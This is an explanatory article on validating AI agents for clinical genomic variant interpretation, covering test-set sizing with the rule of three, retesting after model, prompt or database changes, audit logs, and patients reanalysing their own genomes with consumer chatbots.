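The Association for Diagnostics & Laboratory Medicine (ADLM) includes generative AI in its position statement, *Advancing laboratory medicine through consistent data and responsible oversight*. In its reply to CMS, ADLM (2026) recommends that AI tools meet the same standards of expertise, validation and monitoring as other laboratory testing. This principle is sensible, but each laboratory still has to decide which errors to look for and how many cases to test.

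### How many test cases are enough?

Suppose an agent makes no errors in 300 validation cases. If its true error rate were 1%, it would still have a 4.9% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of making none. The laboratory can therefore be about 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%, but it can't claim that the rate is zero.

Statisticians call the general version the rule of three. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of no errors in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The table shows the highest true error rate that remains plausible, at 95% confidence, when the test finds few or no errors.

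| Errors found | 100 cases | 300 cases | 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0% | 1.0% | 0.3% |
| 1 | 4.7% | 1.6% | 0.5% |
| 2 | 6.2% | 2.1% | 0.6% |

A laboratory that wants to show an error rate below 1% needs about 300 cases if the agent makes no errors, about 475 if it makes one and about 630 if it makes two. The laboratory should choose the number of cases in advance, because adding cases until the result looks good makes the agent seem safer than it is.

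The cases also have to be independent. Running 100 cases three times doesn't produce 300 independent cases, because an agent that fails a case once will often fail it again. A set in which most variants come from a few well-studied genes also has fewer independent cases than its total count.

A random sample contains few examples of rare situations. If 2% of a laboratory's cases involve a drug that the tumour resists, 300 random cases will include about six. An agent that handles all six correctly could still have an error rate of up to 39% on such cases. The laboratory needs separate sets for errors that are rare but harmful, for example:

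- variants that older papers list under a different number;
- papers that describe a neighbouring variant;
- experiments in which the altered protein worked normally;
- database queries that fail or return nothing;
- alterations that make a standard drug ineffective;
- cases in which the evidence doesn't settle the question and the agent should abstain.

These sets contain far more hard cases than daily work does, so the agent's error rate on them differs from its rate in daily work. If resistance cases make up 2% of daily work, and the agent is wrong in 20% of them and 1% of all other cases, its overall error rate is 0.02 × 20% + 0.98 × 1%, or about 1.4%. That average would look acceptable to many laboratories, even though the agent gets one in five resistance cases wrong.

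The laboratory also needs to test the agent on ordinary cases to measure false alarms. Baniahmad and Bani-Ahmad describe software that detects when a blood sample carries the wrong patient's name. At a realistically low rate of mix-ups, between 1% and 67% of its warnings would have been correct, depending on the threshold. A test set in which half the samples were mislabelled would have hidden how often the warnings are wrong when mix-ups are rare.

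### Emedgene at Stanford

The Stanford Medicine Clinical Genomics Laboratory validated Emedgene, AI-assisted software from Illumina that replaced two of the laboratory's older programs. Emedgene ranks a patient's inherited variants and helps specialists curate and report them. A conference abstract, *Validation and Implementation of Emedgene Variant Interpretation and Reporting Software*, describes tests on 37 datasets, seven from public reference samples and 30 from earlier patients in whom the laboratory had reported a total of 88 variants.

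The laboratory tested each stage separately. It compared 13 kinds of annotation and 12 filtering criteria with known answers, checked every report template, and repeated runs to see whether the results stayed the same. It also moved data from the test version of the system to the live one, a step where settings can easily change. According to the abstract, the software met every benchmark and its results agreed with the earlier reports, apart from "appropriate classification updates".

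The abstract describes Emedgene's AI without mentioning a language model. The tests covered annotation, filtering, ranking and the fields of a report, but not free text written by a model. Testing stage by stage would suit an agent too, because it shows where an error started. But a laboratory would also have to test whether each cited paper supports the claim it is cited for and whether the conclusion follows from the evidence.

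The sample is also small for estimating rare errors. Even if the software missed none of the 88 variants, the upper limit on its miss rate would be 3.4% by the rule of three, and somewhat higher if variants from the same patient tend to be missed together. For whole cases, the limit is about 10%. The abstract doesn't report how many harmless variants the software ranked highly, so the extra work for specialists is unknown.

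### When to test again

A validation applies only to the version the laboratory tested. Conventional software usually stays the same until someone installs an update, but an agent depends on a model, instructions and databases that can change separately.

| Change | What can go wrong | What to retest |
|---|---|---|
| Model | New kinds of error, even if the average score improves | The full set, including the rare cases |
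| Prompt or harness | More refusals, or made-up values after a failed query | The full set |
| Database | Moved fields or changed classifications | Stored queries with known answers, and cases that rely on changed records |
| Genome build | Coordinates that point to different bases | Every step that uses a coordinate |
| Guideline | A different class from the same evidence | The rule engine, and old cases whose class changes |

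Even a planned change can be hard to test. ACMG's list includes a project on moving from the older genome build to GRCh38. Laboratories that built their software on the older build have probably never switched builds and so have no earlier validation plan to follow. The next version of the classification guideline will require similar work because it changes the points and divides uncertain variants into new subgroups that laboratories may want to report.

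A laboratory learns most from a retest when it runs the old and new versions on the same cases and a specialist examines every difference, because two versions can have the same accuracy but fail on different patients. A quick check of 59 cases has a 95% chance of exposing at least one example of a new fault that affects 5% of cases. Detecting rarer faults takes far more cases, so a quick check can't replace the full set after a change of model.

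An agent's performance can change without any action by the laboratory. In a 2024 study in NEJM AI, researchers at Mass General Brigham tested whether generative AI could recognise papers with useful evidence about a variant. They found that the same input could give different answers (nondeterminism) and that performance changed over time (drift). The models they tested are long out of date, but a laboratory that uses a model over the internet still has reason to fix the exact version where the provider allows it and to rerun a small set of cases regularly.

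### What the audit log must hold

Months after a report, a doctor may ask why the laboratory called a variant likely pathogenic. Rerunning the agent may not answer the question, because the model may give a different answer, the database may have changed, or the provider may have retired the model. The log therefore has to preserve the evidence as it was on the day:

- **The patient's data:** the variant file, genome build and transcript.
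- **The system:** the exact versions of the model, prompt, harness and tools, with their settings.
- **The searches:** each query, its status, the full result, and the database's release or the date of access.
- **The sources:** the passages, tables and figures behind each claim, with the paper's name for the variant.
- **The decision:** the criteria and their strengths, the guideline version, and the result of every automatic check.
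- **The review:** the agent's draft, the specialist's changes, and who signed the report and when.

The log should also keep failed attempts, including any search the agent repeated with a looser filter. *Responsible Use of Large Language Models in Microbial Genomics and Bioinformatics* (Ang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that systems combining a model with databases and code improve reproducibility only if someone documents and reviews the sources, database versions, settings and outputs.

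If a log stores the criteria and the evidence for them, fixed code can recompute the class from the criteria and always get the same result. A specialist can judge whether the evidence justified the criteria. The model's explanation is less useful because the evidence in it may differ from the evidence experts cite, even when the model's answer is right.

If a journal retracts a paper or a database corrects an entry, a searchable log also lets the laboratory find every report that relied on it and contact the doctors concerned.

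### Patients who reanalyse their own genomes

All these safeguards assume that a laboratory controls the agent. Samuel Finlayson and Heidi Rehm question that assumption in *When Genomic Reanalysis Leaves the Laboratory*, a 2026 commentary in NEJM AI on the study of unsolved cases at Boston Children's Hospital.

According to the summary in NSGC Perspectives' *AI/ML in Genomics and Genetic Counseling*, Finlayson and Rehm expect more patients to use consumer AI on their own genomes. Professional advice is unlikely to stop a family that has waited years for an answer, so they propose making the practice safer through measures such as protecting privacy, sharing data, and having accredited services do the clinical interpretation.

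Accrediting the interpretation separately from the search would let a patient look for candidate variants with any tool, then take a finding to a qualified service that checks the evidence and classifies the variant under recognised rules. US law doesn't yet have an obvious place for such a service, which might never handle a blood sample. CMS has requested comments on laboratories that interpret data without a specimen (Discoveries in Health Policy, 2026), and the outcome could determine whether the proposal is practical.

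The Boston study doesn't show what patients would achieve alone. Its diagnoses depended on prepared data, expert review and laboratory confirmation, although NSGC Perspectives describes them as the result of "minimal expert input". TechInformed's *Boston Children's uses AI to diagnose previously unsolved rare diseases* points out that the researchers didn't present the method as a diagnostic tool for consumers. A patient who uploads an unfiltered file to a chatbot has none of these safeguards and would probably get more false leads.

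Those leads would go to specialists who already have too little time. Someone would have to pay for the extra reviews, and wealthier patients might be served first. The service would also often need a new sample, because an uploaded file may be inaccurate or belong to someone other than the sender.

Medical device law may not cover a general chatbot used to interpret genomes. The FDA's guidance treats software that gives patients medical recommendations as a device, but the definition depends on the software's intended purpose, and the chatbot's developer could argue that it never intended the product for this use.

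Patients who never reach the service are the hardest to protect. If a chatbot wrongly tells someone that a variant is harmless, they have no reason to ask for a second opinion and may skip the check-ups that would have found a tumour early. Accreditation helps patients who bring a false alarm to a specialist, but not those who are falsely reassured and never consult one.
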